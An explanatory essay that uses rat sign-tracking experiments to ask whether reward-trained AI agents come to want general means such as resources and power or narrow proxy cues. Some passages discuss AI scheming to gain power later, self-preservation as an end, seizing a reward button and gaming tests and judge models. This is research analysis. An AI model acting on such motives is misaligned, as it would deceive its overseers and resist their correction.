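# Whether learned wanting of reward cues leads to convergent drives or to scattered proxy goals

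## Sign-tracking, wanted cues and the idea of convergent drives

In sign-tracking, an animal approaches and handles a cue that predicts a reward, even though the reward arrives elsewhere and does not depend on this behaviour. The standard example is a laboratory rat that licks and gnaws a metal lever because the lever's appearance signals that food is coming. Psychologists have studied sign-tracking since the late 1960s. In recent decades they have used it largely as a model of addiction, because sights and places associated with a drug can tempt a user long after they have resolved to stop.

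Sign-tracking also bears on a dispute about artificial intelligence. Developers train many AI systems by rewarding their behaviour. If a rat fed in a box with a lever can come to want the lever, a system trained on reward might come to want things its designers never had in mind. One view is that these would be broadly useful things, such as resources and control, and that systems with quite different training would want the same ones. The other is that each system would want a set of narrow things that happened to accompany reward in its own training. The rat's behaviour seems at first to fit both views, so the details of the experiment matter.

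### The lever experiment

Meyer, Cogan and Robinson (2014), in *The Form of a Conditioned Stimulus Can Influence the Degree to Which…*, describe a typical version. A rat first learns where food comes from when, on each of two days, 50 banana-flavoured pellets drop at intervals into a food cup in the wall of a small chamber. Then, in each training trial, a lever with a light behind it slides out of the wall next to the cup and stays out for eight seconds. As it slides back, a pellet drops into the cup. The next trial begins after a pause of between 30 and 150 seconds. The rat gets 25 trials a day for five days, while sensors count how often it moves the lever and how often it puts its nose in the cup. The rats were not hungry in the usual experimental sense, since they had free access to food outside the sessions.

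The pellet comes whether the rat presses the lever, bites it or ignores it. Psychologists call such a procedure Pavlovian, after Pavlov's experiments with dogs. The animal learns that one event predicts another, whereas in an instrumental (or operant) procedure it has to do something to get the reward.

Some rats respond efficiently, glancing at the lever and then going to the cup to wait, often sniffing and nibbling inside it. This is called goal-tracking. Other rats run to the lever and nibble, sniff and bite it until it withdraws, and only then fetch the pellet. These rats also know where the food is. Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, found that their rats reached the reward about 0.6 seconds after the lever withdrew, whether they favoured the lever or the cup.

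How common is each type? Meyer, Lovic and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience*, pooled the records of 1,878 rats that had gone through nearly identical training. They gave each rat a score between −1 (cup only) and +1 (lever only):

score = ⅓ × [ (L − C)/(L + C) + (pL − pC) + (tC − tL)/8 ]

Here L and C are the numbers of lever and cup contacts while the lever is out, pL and pC are the shares of trials with at least one contact, and tL and tC are the average delays before the rat reaches each, in seconds out of a possible eight. Averaging over the last two days and setting cut-offs at −0.5 and +0.5, the researchers classed 35% of the rats as sign-trackers, 30% as goal-trackers and 35% as in between. They call the cut-offs somewhat arbitrary and report that the mix varies between suppliers and even between batches from one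 supplier.

The true share of sign-trackers may well be higher. In *Behavioral microanalyses refine sign-tracking characterization and uncover different response dynamics*, Townsend and Smith filmed their rats instead of relying on the sensors. Most of the rats with intermediate scores spent their time on the lever, sniffing, grabbing and biting it without moving it enough to trigger the sensors.

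Still, individuals do differ, though not in how well they learn. Both types pick up their habits at about the same rate, and rats that get levers and pellets at unrelated times develop neither habit. Heredity plays a part, since breeders can produce lines of rats that lean one way or the other. Meyer and colleagues also cite evidence that early adversity raises the proportion of sign-trackers.

### Where the finding came from

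Pavlov could hardly have seen sign-tracking, because he kept his dogs in harness to measure their saliva. Heck, Quertemont and Anselme (2026) remark in *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* that some of the dogs might have walked up to the bell if they had been free. In the 1930s Karl Zener let dogs move about. Some took a small step towards the bell before backing up to eat, while others glanced at it and then fixed their eyes on the food pan.

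The modern work began in 1968, when Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins tested whether a pigeon would learn to peck a lit disc without shaping, the slow process of rewarding a bird for movements that come closer and closer to a peck. They lit the disc and then delivered grain to a feeder below it, whatever the bird did. Lewon and Domjan (2026) recount in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* that 68 of 70 pigeons pecked the disc at some point in 160 trials, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40. This surprised psychologists, who regarded pecking as a textbook case of behaviour that an animal learns from its consequences.

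Accidental reward could explain why a pigeon keeps pecking, since a bird that happens to peck just before grain arrives will peck more. But it cannot explain the first peck, which came sooner when light preceded grain than when the two were unrelated or came in reverse order. Williams and Williams tested the explanation further by cancelling the grain on every trial in which the bird pecked. All ten pigeons that started out under this rule began to peck anyway, and nine of them kept it up. Other birds, which had earlier earned grain by pecking, went on for more than 1,000 trials at only slightly lower rates. A learner that merely repeated whatever had been rewarded would have stopped, because each of these pecks lost the bird food.

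Rats behave similarly, though they change how they handle the lever. When Townsend and Smith cancelled the food whenever a rat moved the lever, the rats moved it less often, but film showed that many were still interested in it and kept biting and sniffing it.

*Beyond dopamine* (Datta, Datta and colleagues, 2026) credits Eliot Hearst and Herbert Jenkins (1974) with the term "sign-trackers" and Robert Boakes (1977) with "goal-trackers". By then researchers had moved from pigeons and discs to rats and retractable levers, and had noticed that the animals' behaviour depended on the reward. Rats lick and gnaw a lever that predicts food, but mostly sniff and paw one that predicts pleasurable electrical stimulation of the brain.

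### What it takes for a cue to be wanted

An animal might approach a lever out of habit or curiosity, so approach alone is weak evidence of wanting. Researchers therefore look for three signs: the cue attracts the animal, the animal will work for the cue and even learn something new to get it, and the cue makes the animal seek the reward more vigorously.

To test whether a rat will work for the lever, the experimenter removes the food cup after training and puts in two holes. A nose-poke into one hole brings the lever out for a few seconds, and a poke into the other does nothing. Neither produces food. A rat that keeps poking for the lever is treating it as a conditioned reinforcer, meaning a stimulus that an animal will work for because of its past pairing with reward. Lewon and Domjan describe an early experiment by William Estes on the energising effect. Rats first heard a tone that preceded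 food in a chamber without a lever, and later learned to press a lever for food. When Estes then played the tone while the lever was available, they pressed more, although the tone had never been linked to pressing.

The marks tend to occur together, but the correlation is loose. In two datasets that Meyer and colleagues reanalysed, a rat's approach score correlated at 0.62 and 0.64 with how hard it worked for the lever, which leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. Goal-trackers also work a little for the lever. Cue-wanting, in which a learner comes to find a reward cue attractive and worth working for in itself, is therefore a matter of degree.

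The usual explanation is the theory of incentive salience, which Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge developed from the late 1980s on. Incentive salience is the motivational pull that makes a cue or a reward wanted. It differs from liking, which is the pleasure of having the thing, and from expecting, which is the knowledge that something is coming. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) trace the idea to an experiment that contradicted their belief, shared by most of their colleagues, that the brain chemical dopamine produces pleasure. They destroyed 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains and watched the animals' faces, because rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. The rats no longer ate, drank or pursued anything of their own accord, but they still licked their lips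 when sugar solution ran into their mouths, which showed that they liked it even though they had stopped wanting it.

Wanting can also occur without liking. In an experiment that Robinson and Berridge recount, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for salt water. The users said both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Because wanting and liking can separate, we can ask what a learner wants without first settling whether it feels anything.

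Dopamine also supplies the best-known evidence that wanting a cue is different from expecting a reward. In *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011) studied two lines of selectively bred rats, one that reliably sign-tracks and one that reliably goal-tracks. They measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain, over six days of lever training. In the sign-trackers, the burst of dopamine at the lever grew while the burst at the food shrank. The goal-trackers showed no such shift, and their burst at the food persisted. Ordinary rats of each type showed the same patterns. When the team trained rats under a drug that blocks dopamine and then tested them without it, the goal-tracking line had fully learned its habit, but the sign-tracking line showed no sign of having learned.

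On a rival account, dopamine carries a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Many learning algorithms use the same quantity as a teaching signal. As an animal learns that a cue predicts food, the food stops being surprising and the cue becomes the first unexpected sign of reward, so the dopamine signal should move from food to cue. This happens in sign-trackers. But goal-trackers predict the food equally well, and their signal doesn't move, although Flagel and colleagues concede that a prediction-error signal might exist elsewhere in a goal-tracker's brain.

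Heck and colleagues describe attempts to combine the two accounts. In these, sign-trackers tend to rely on model-free learning, which attaches a stored value to a cue and acts on it. Goal-trackers tend to rely on model-based learning, which records what leads to what and works out an action's value when it is needed. Schad, Smolka and colleagues (2020) found a matching split among 129 men, using eye movements and brain scans. The human evidence as a whole is more uneven. Heck, Durieux and colleagues (2024), in *Implementations of sign- and goal-tracking behavior in humans*, found 48 studies that differ widely in method and even in how they define sign-tracking.

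It matters little here which account of dopamine is correct, because under either one, learning can attach value to the cue itself. This happens far more in some learners than in others given the same training.

### Networks, goals and means

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In reinforcement learning, the network acts in some setting, such as a video game or a computer on which it has to fix a faulty program. A scoring rule turns the result into a number, the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make actions that led to high scores more likely. Many things come before any given reward, and the algorithm has to divide the credit among them, a problem called credit assignment.

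Designers choose the reward, but they don't directly choose what the trained network will pursue in a new situation. Here, a network "wants" something if it steers towards it, gives up other things for it and finds new routes to it when the old ones close. These are roughly the criteria used in rat experiments, and they imply nothing about whether the network has feelings.

Philosophers distinguish a final goal, which an agent pursues for itself, from a means, which it pursues for the sake of something else. An agent that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to sell shoes would both do better with more money and computing power, and neither could do much if it were switched off. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with a wide range of final goals would find the same means useful, including resources, survival and power. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for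 something close to it in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in 2012. Others have since proved versions of it for idealised agents that choose the best plan.

In its basic form, the thesis covers only what would be useful to an agent, not how the agent acquires a motive to get it. That motive can arise in two quite different ways.

### Acquired drives and planned drives

Here, a convergent drive means a standing motive to get or keep some widely useful means. An agent can arrive at one by planning. For example, it might work out that money would help it reach its final goal, and so pursue money. This motive derives from the final goal, so it should vanish as soon as the agent sees that money no longer helps. Learning could also instill the drive directly. If money came before reward often enough in training, it might become attractive in its own right, and the agent would then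 keep wanting it even in situations where no sensible plan would involve pursuing it.

Animal researchers can tell such cases apart by making the reward unpleasant and checking whether the behaviour changes. Morrison and colleagues trained 48 rats with a lever and drops of sugar water. Then, in the home cage without the lever, they let half of the rats drink sugar water and immediately gave them an injection that made them ill. The other half got the same drink and injection on different days, so they had no reason to link the sugar with illness. Back in the chamber, the lever came out as before but no sugar followed, so the rats could not learn by tasting it there that the lever now led to something unpleasant. They could only infer this by combining what they had learned about the lever with what they had learned about the sugar. The rats that had learned to dislike sugar visited the cup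 less. Their interest in the lever did not fall, and it rose relative to cup visits.

So the goal-trackers behaved like planners, whose interest in the cup depended on what it would contain, while the sign-trackers behaved as though the lever had acquired a value of its own. Two other groups have also reported that sign-trackers are less sensitive to a spoiled reward, but Derman and colleagues have contested the finding, according to *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking*, a paper on how the spacing of trials affects the two behaviours. The logic of the test holds whether or not the finding is right, and it also applies to machines.

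When reward trains an agent over many situations, do the things it comes to want for their own sake tend to be broadly useful means, which agents with different training would also come to want? Or does it tend to form proxy attachments, which are motives aimed at something that merely accompanied reward in one particular training history? For an agent trained to repair programs, spare computing time would be a broadly useful means, while the green tick that its test software displays on success would merely accompany reward.

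Taken by itself, the lever experiment is a clear case of a proxy attachment, because the rat learns to want a lever that gets it nothing. But the chamber contains only one cue and one kind of food, and nothing in it is useful for many purposes. The experiment therefore doesn't show what an animal would want if a local cue and a generally useful one both predicted the food. Answering that takes experiments that vary the cue.

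An experiment could test for acquired convergent drives by training several agents on different rewards, with a resource that helps in all of the tasks. If the agents have acquired such a drive, they should all pursue the resource and keep pursuing it for a while after it becomes useless, as the sign-trackers did with the lever. Ideally, they would also pursue a new kind of resource that does the same job. If they wanted only the familiar one, they would have learned to want that particular resource rather than resources in general.

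A test for scattered attachments would keep the reward fixed and change an incidental feature of training, such as the colour or timing of a signal. If what the agent wants changes with that feature, and the agent passes over an equally useful resource that looks unfamiliar, then its wants depend on the details of training.

A drive that comes from planning would not require its object to have been paired with reward. The agent would seek out a means it had never encountered once it understood what the means was useful for, and would stop seeking it when it was no longer useful.

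Much behaviour fits all of these explanations. Suppose an agent takes extra computing time during a task, and the extra time would help it finish. It may have planned this, it may have come to want computing time in general, or it may be repeating a move that worked in training. Only cases where the useful action differs from the one rewarded in training can separate these possibilities. The motives can also combine. An agent with an odd attachment, such as to green ticks, could still work out that money and computing power would bring it more of them.

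## The view that general means come to be wanted for themselves

Money is useful to almost any agent that plans, and it is the usual example of a means that people come to want for its own sake. John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), pointed out that money is no more desirable in itself than a heap of shiny pebbles, since it is valuable only for what it buys. Yet many people would rather have money than spend it, and their desire for it can keep growing while their other desires fade.

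Mill explained this by association. Money, power and fame help people get nearly everything else they want, so they take on some of the attraction of those things. He thought power and fame also give some pleasure of their own, but attract people mostly because they help satisfy other desires. In some people, the desire for them becomes stronger than every desire they first served.

The rat comes to want its lever in a similar way, but the lever signals only one kind of pellet, while money can buy anything on sale. Mill attributed the strength of the desire for money to that breadth. If he was right, learners should tend to want for their own sake the things that serve the most purposes, and learners with quite different needs should end up wanting the same things.

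He also described a second route, through habit. People keep doing what they once did for a reason, and may come to desire a thing only because they have pursued it for so long.

Mill needed this observation for his ethical argument that people desire nothing as an end except happiness, so he had to count the miser's money as part of the miser's happiness. G. E. Moore (1903) called this a glaring contradiction in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*. His objection does not challenge the psychological observation that people can come to want money for itself. A bigger weakness is that Mill relied only on introspection and everyday observation. An old man who saves more than he will ever spend may be afraid of falling ill rather than want money for itself.

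### Skinner's generalized reinforcers

Ninety years later the psychologist B. F. Skinner (1953) gave a more exact account in *Operant Behavior*, a chapter of *Science and Human Behavior*. A signal that an animal has learned to connect only with food affects its behavior only while it is hungry. If the same signal has also come before water and sexual contact, it will nearly always work, because the animal will probably lack at least one of the three at any given moment. Skinner called such a signal a generalized reinforcer. His argument shows that a generalized reinforcer works more of the time, but not that it would have a stronger effect than a food signal on an animal that is hungry now.

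Money was his main example, but he thought there were many others. People usually have to handle the physical world successfully before they get food, warmth or anything else, so success in controlling things should become rewarding whatever they need. He suggested that this is why people enjoy crafts, billiards and tennis. Other people's attention, approval and submission should become rewarding in the same way, because so much else depends on them. Eventually these reinforcers work even when no other reward follows. A bully enjoys submission that he makes no use of, and a miser may starve rather than spend his money.

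Skinner conceded that some of this may be inborn. Babies enjoy a rattle that has never brought them food, and evolution may well have favoured animals that like to make things happen. Money is a clearer example of learned wanting than power or control, because nobody is born wanting banknotes and parents can watch a child come to want them.

He also gave a reason for money's strength that doesn't depend on how much it buys. Money has a definite physical form, so people paid in it can tell exactly what they have earned and what they earned it for. Attention and approval are harder to make out, so they reinforce behaviour less consistently. Influence, or having many options open, may be as useful as money, but neither has a definite form, and a learner can hardly become attached to something it cannot pick out. Experiments in which animals earn tokens that buy either one thing or several test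 the part of the argument about breadth.

### The argument from many tasks

For a network, the current task acts somewhat like hunger or thirst in an animal, because it determines what is worth having at the moment. Suppose a developer trains one agent to repair programs, plan deliveries, answer research questions and play strategy games. The green tick comes before reward only in the programming tasks, and the other tasks have their own signals of success. But information helps in all of them, computing time or money helps in most, and the agent can't do any of them if someone has switched it off.

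Whenever an agent does well after getting more information or resources, training strengthens whatever in the network led it to get them. This happens in nearly every kind of task, whereas training strengthens a tendency to chase green ticks in only one kind. Another developer's agent may never see a green tick, but it will have much the same experience with resources, so both agents should come to want resources, however much their other desires differ.

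Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) come closest to stating this view in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. Their working rule is that, other things equal, a network is more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. Many real tasks require resources, they write, which could lead to "the goal of acquiring resources being consistently reinforced". They add in a note that such a goal will probably remain useful after training for roughly the same reasons that it earned reward during training. They also suggest a strict definition of "goal" that covers only things a network pursues even when they serve no further purpose. Under that definition, the network would want resources as an end.

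The wording comes from a passage on spurious correlations, which are accidental links between reward and some feature of the training tasks. Ngo and colleagues expect a wider range of tasks to remove many of these links, but suggest that the link between reward and resources might survive. This would support the view, because variety would then remove the local cues and leave the general means. But they offer it only as a possibility and cite no experiment in which it happened.

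In a small experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent kept pursuing a means after it stopped being useful. The agent earned reward for opening boxes, and each box took one key. In training there were more boxes than keys, so every key was worth having. When the researchers made keys plentiful and boxes scarce, the agent kept collecting keys after it had more than it could use. But keys were a means only in that game, and the result fits equally well with the rival view that agents learn scattered proxy goals.

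The argument from many tasks also assumes that a network can recognise money in one task and timber in another as the same sort of thing. Otherwise training will strengthen separate habits rather than form a general desire for resources. There is some evidence that networks can generalise this far. OpenAI trained the language model InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it then followed instructions in French too. Ngo and colleagues infer that it had learned something about obedience that holds across languages. However, an instruction and its translation have far more in common than money and timber do.

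The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has raised the idea twice without relying on it. In a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he allows that an agent might want power for its own sake because power went along with good performance in training, and then turns to power as a means. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), he considers why an AI system might behave well in training in order to gain power later. Among the less standard explanations is that the system values its own survival, or the empowerment of AI systems generally, as an end. He judges that a number of these explanations are more speculative or require the system to have much more specific goals.

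Carlsmith's 2022 report also describes an experiment in which agents learned to control objects without being rewarded for it. OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them, but neither team earned any for touching the objects. Both teams still learned to use them, and the hiders even locked away ramps that only the seekers needed. But control of the objects was useful throughout, so we cannot tell from the games whether the agents wanted it for itself.

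### The case against piecemeal motives

Alex Mallen's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) gives a further reason to expect varied training to produce general motives. In his model, a motive is whatever in the network pushes it towards actions it expects to bring about a certain outcome, and training strengthens the motives whose actions earn reward. An agent could score well with what he calls a kludge, an assortment of narrow motives that each suit one part of training. For example, it might want to pass the tests when it writes programs and to please the reader when it chats.

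The kludge does badly on a new kind of task that none of its motives fits. If the agent still understands what would earn reward there, a general motive will produce the right action at once, and training will strengthen it. This happens with each new kind of task, so the general motive grows stronger relative to the narrow ones. Mallen compares this to language models, which mostly learn general patterns instead of memorising texts because a pattern that helps predict many texts gets strengthened more often.

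The general motives Mallen has in mind, however, are a desire for reward itself, or for something else close to what keeps the motive in place, and a long-term goal that gives the agent a reason to perform well in training so as to have influence later. Neither is a desire for resources. In a footnote, he notes that a motive such as gathering resources in programming tasks would not earn the highest reward unless the agent had other motives too. An agent that wanted only computing time would collect it and never repair the program. His argument therefore gives more reason to doubt narrow motives than to expect agents to want general means for themselves.

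He also concedes that training may not be varied enough for the argument to apply. Developers may use only a handful of kinds of reward, such as a set of tests and a model that scores answers, and then one narrow motive for each would be enough. The argument depends on the variety of things that earn reward, which may be small even when the tasks cover every subject. An agent can also act faster on narrow motives, because it doesn't first have to work out what a general aim requires.

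Mallen also suggests that "the instrumental becomes the terminal". An agent with some long-term goal might earn reward only so that its developers will keep using it. If it never needs to do anything else in training, the parts of the network that hold the original goal go unused and may fade, leaving an agent that wants reward for its own sake. This is closer to Mill's point about habit than to his point about association, since the means becomes an end because the original end is lost.

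The same thing could happen with resources only if pursuing them and pursuing the original goal almost always led to the same actions in training. In Mallen's example, pursuing reward and pursuing the long-term goal lead to the same actions because earning reward is always the right move. Gathering resources often isn't, since at some point the agent has to stop gathering and finish the job.

### When the reward itself credits the means

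In the arguments so far, the agent earns reward for results and may come to value the means by itself. It can also learn to value the means from the people who supply the reward. Developers often ask people to choose between pairs of short records of an agent's behaviour, fit a reward function to those choices, and train the agent on it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) illustrates the problem with Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream, perhaps for the taste or perhaps for her health. An assistant that infers she loves vegetables will never look for a healthier ice cream.

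A common method for inferring reward from people's preferences assumes that they prefer whichever record of an agent's behaviour contains more reward. But people also consider what is likely to happen next, so they favour an agent that is about to succeed over one that is making no progress. The algorithm does not account for these expectations, so it counts the reward that people expect later as if the agent had already received it.

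The simplest example has three states. In the waiting state the agent receives no reward, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. When it succeeds, it moves to the means, where it loses 1 for every step. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and then sends it back to the waiting state. The agent should therefore pass through the means as quickly as possible.

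Now suppose the learned reward, or proxy, is correct everywhere except at the means, where it pays M/20. Take M = 20 and ε = 0.01. A full round then lasts 102 steps on average, with 100 steps of waiting, one at the means and one at the goal. The averages per step are:

| What the agent does | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the waiting state | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps going round | (−1 + 20)/102 ≈ 0.19 | (1 + 20)/102 ≈ 0.21 |
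| Stays at the means | −1 | 1 |

An agent that maximises the proxy will stop at the means for good, which is the worst it can do under the true reward. A much smaller error in the proxy can have the same effect. By the formulas in the appendix to a longer version of the paper from 2025, the agent will get stuck at the means if the proxy reward there is above about 0.2, which is 1% of the reward for reaching the goal. Whether it gets stuck also depends on how often it can reach the goal. If the wait lasted 15 steps on average, the agent would earn a proxy reward of about 1.24 per step over a round, and it would carry on to the goal.

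Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result for the same three states. Let r be the true reward of a state and V its value, meaning how good a position it is once we count everything it leads to. They study any proxy r̂ that blends the two:

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V

Here c is positive and only rescales the proxy, k only shifts it, and β measures how much the proxy wrongly counts value as reward. If β stays above some fixed level, however small, the agent will stop at the means when M is large enough and ε is small enough.

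Learning from comparisons can make β as large as possible. If people compare single steps from the same starting point by where they lead, and the algorithm has unlimited data, the proxy equals V apart from a constant. With the numbers above, the proxy would place the means 18.6 points and the goal 19.8 points above the waiting state, so the means would get about 94% of the goal's credit. With longer records, the proxy becomes a mixture of reward and value.

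Something like this has happened in practice. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward function learned in this way. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, but the learned function rewarded it for being at the top of the ladder, so it stayed there. Hand-written rewards can have the same flaw. In a simulation by Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), an agent rewarded for steering a bicycle closer to a destination learned to ride in circles indefinitely. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues think their definition of blending is probably too strict for real reward functions.

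Their result shows that training can turn a means into an end, but it gives no reason to expect that means to be a general one. Reaching the top of a ladder was a means specific to one video game. To produce a convergent drive, people would have to favour the same means across many tasks. They might well do so, since someone judging an agent's work will probably like it to gather information or secure a budget before it acts. But the same person may mark it down for taking more than it needs.

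Marklund and colleagues apply the idea to one general means, staying switched on. Suppose people want an agent to shut down, and the agent receives the learned reward for taking steps toward shutdown. The agent then has a reason to keep taking such steps without ever finishing, because shutdown would end the reward. Marklund and colleagues describe this as self-preservation treated as an end. On their account, though, the agent values the steps and stays on to be rewarded for more of them, so self-preservation is still a means.

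### From useful to credited

The main objection to this view is that something can be useful in every task without training teaching the agent to want it. Staying switched on is the clearest case. If nobody ever switches the agent off during a training task, it is running whether it succeeds or fails, so staying on isn't linked with a higher score and training doesn't strengthen it. The same is true of computing time if every task comes with the same fixed allowance. The view can therefore apply only to means that the agent sometimes has more of and sometimes less, preferably because of its own actions.

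Even then, a learning rule may credit something narrower than the resource, such as the particular button that requests more time. How it divides credit between a resource and a local cue depends on how reliable and noticeable each is. It may also credit something wider, the ability to work out what a task requires. Varied training will include tasks in which gathering extra resources wastes effort, and on those tasks an agent that gathers them only when they help will outscore one that always gathers them. The variety that is supposed to favour general means therefore also favours agents that can tell when those means are worth having. Ngo and colleagues allow for this in a note, suggesting that a network might learn a goal together with narrow exceptions for cases in which pursuing it was not rewarded.

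Defenders of the view have to show that getting more of some means led to more reward in training even when the local cues stayed the same. They also have to show that the agent passes two tests for an acquired drive: it still wants the means when it is useless, and it wants unfamiliar forms of it. Skinner's miser passes the first test because he clings to money that no longer does him any good, but we don't know whether he would also hoard cigarettes in a prison where they serve as currency.

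## The view that training leaves scattered attachments to local cues

On a rival view, reward leaves an agent with many separate motives, each tied to whatever came before reward in one part of its training. Alex Turner, who wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, developed this view from 2022 on. Steven Byrnes, who studies what the brain's way of learning implies for AI, holds a similar view for somewhat different reasons. All three argued against the common assumption that an agent trained by reward will come to want reward itself.

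### What reward does to a network

Turner pointed out that reward is a signal to the training algorithm, which uses it to decide how to change the network. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods of this kind, the agent attempts a task and the algorithm then changes the weights by

Δθ = α · R · Σ ∇ log π(a | s)

θ stands for the weights, R for the reward and α for a small constant. π(a | s) is the probability the network gives action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely there. The sum runs over every action in the attempt. R only scales the update, and the network need not receive it as input. A high reward makes everything the agent did in that attempt somewhat more likely in similar situations, including moves that contributed nothing. It takes many attempts for the useful moves to become more likely than the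 others.

Suppose a person trains an agent by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The agent's network is presumably processing the rubbish, the bin and its own arm then, so the press strengthens rules such as "when there is rubbish in the middle of the view, grab it". Later the agent learns what the button does. Turner argues that expecting it to want button presses is like expecting it to want blue walls because it was trained in a blue room. He sees no reason why it should seize the button, because training has never strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of button presses.

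The comparison is a little awkward for the view he is defending, since sign-trackers do come to want a lever that merely accompanied reward. But the lever comes out just before the food, whereas a wall is always there, so the animal can't use the wall to predict when food is coming.

Turner's opponents reply that training selects networks for high reward and should therefore produce networks that seek it. He answers that evolution selected animals for leaving descendants, yet few animals care about leaving descendants as such. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. An agent with any of these three motives would score the same. His account of reward leads to proxy attachments because training can favour anything that reliably accompanied reward.

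He has since qualified the account. He originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, but soon added that it can also build new ones. In 2025 he conceded that a language model has read about reward before its reward training begins, so it may think about reward from the start, and training may strengthen those thoughts. Critics had also argued that when doing the task and earning reward call for different actions, an agent that understands its situation will score higher by choosing whatever earns reward. So an agent might end up wanting reward itself, which would be neither a scattered attachment nor a learned drive for resources.

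### Many motives, each with its own trigger

Pope and Turner first applied the idea to people, in what they call shard theory. CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, summarised it in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). When someone sees a friend smile, the brain registers a reward and strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. After enough of these events, the person has a "shard" that influences their decisions when certain situations activate it. The theory holds that a person's values are a collection of shards.

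*Shard Theory*, an overview on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, extends the definition to artificial networks. In these networks, too, a shard that leads to reward becomes more likely to activate on similar input. A 2023 interview with Pope on the podcast AXRP was introduced with the question of whether superhuman AI would ruthlessly pursue one coherent aim or have "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

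Shard theory gives a reason to expect many motives, but it is less specific about their aims. A shard could be aimed at friendship, which is hardly a local cue. The definition also allows a shard for gathering resources that switches on in nearly every task, which would be close to what Mill and Skinner had in mind. To predict that the motives will be narrow, the theory needs a further claim about which things get credit for a reward. Turner later became less committed to forecasting shards because he expected the most important systems to be language models with tools attached, and doubted that the networks inside them would have strong goals of their own.

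### The button and the lever

Byrnes thinks reward-trained agents tend to want conspicuous things in the world that came just before reward. He means agents that keep learning throughout their lives and judge every plan with a value function, a learned estimate of how good things are and will be. Whenever a situation turns out better than estimated, the algorithm raises the estimate for that situation and others like it, so value spreads backwards from the reward to whatever regularly comes before it.

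In Byrnes's example, an agent earns reward each time someone presses a big red button on a wall. The agent can see the button, so it will probably come to want the button pressed and will take control of it if it can. It could get the same reward by breaking open the wall and shorting the wire behind the button. Byrnes doesn't expect it to want to do this, even if it understands the wiring, because it would judge the plan with the same value function that has learned to favour button presses. If it ever did short the wire, it would get "hooked" and want to do so again. Similarly, knowing how an addictive drug works doesn't make people crave it.

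The lever in the rat experiment fits Byrnes's description well. It is conspicuous, it comes out eight seconds before the pellet, and sign-trackers go to it although they know where the food will be. Heck and colleagues (2026) say more generally that reward cues draw animals and people toward them even when they don't deliberately intend to approach. The rat is in one respect a better example than Byrnes's own, because pressing his button produces the reward, whereas approaching the lever gets the rat nothing. But his claim doesn't explain the goal-trackers, who go through the same training and mostly ignore the lever.

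Byrnes mentions sign-tracking in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), but not as support for his claim about AI. The essay discusses an experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge in which a lever came out for eight seconds and a device then sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats learned to dislike the lever, and one pressed itself against the opposite wall. After an injection that made them crave salt, they ran to the lever and gnawed it as soon as it appeared, although they had never tasted the salt water while craving salt. Byrnes writes in a footnote that rats in such experiments can't affect what happens to them, so they end up doing something "somewhat random", and he gives sign-tracking and goal-tracking as an example.

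Rats gnaw the lever, and they also learn to poke their noses into a hole just to bring it out. Excitement alone might explain the gnawing, which would then tell us little about what rats want, but it doesn't explain the nose-poking. The parallel therefore holds up better than his footnote suggests. The salt experiment complicates the parallel, because the lever's attraction changed at once with the rat's needs, which shows that a cue doesn't always carry a fixed value of its own.

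Byrnes sets another limit on his claim in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), where he argues that continued learning fits an agent's desires more and more closely to the reward function, including its errors. An agent that learned for long enough might force people to give it good feedback. It keeps desires peculiar to its own history only if learning stops early, or if it avoids the experiences that would change them, as Byrnes avoids cigarettes. Those desires could depend on the order of events in training, or even on the random numbers used to start it. Still, the pigeons pecked for more than 1,000 trials even though each peck lost them grain, which suggests that long experience doesn't always correct an attachment.

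### A bundle of motives that earns full reward

Mallen's kludge, the assortment of narrow motives described earlier, shows how an agent could keep such attachments and still get a perfect score in training. Mallen considers a programming agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a model that judges the answer. Suppose there are ten tests, one of which is faulty and accepts only wrong output, and the judging model gives up to five points. An agent that just wants correct code passes nine tests and gets perhaps three points from the judge, for a total of 12. If it also wants to pass any faulty test it meets, it gets 13. If it wants to please the judge as well, it gets all 15. An agent that wanted reward itself would also get 15, so training on this reward would not favor it over the kludge.

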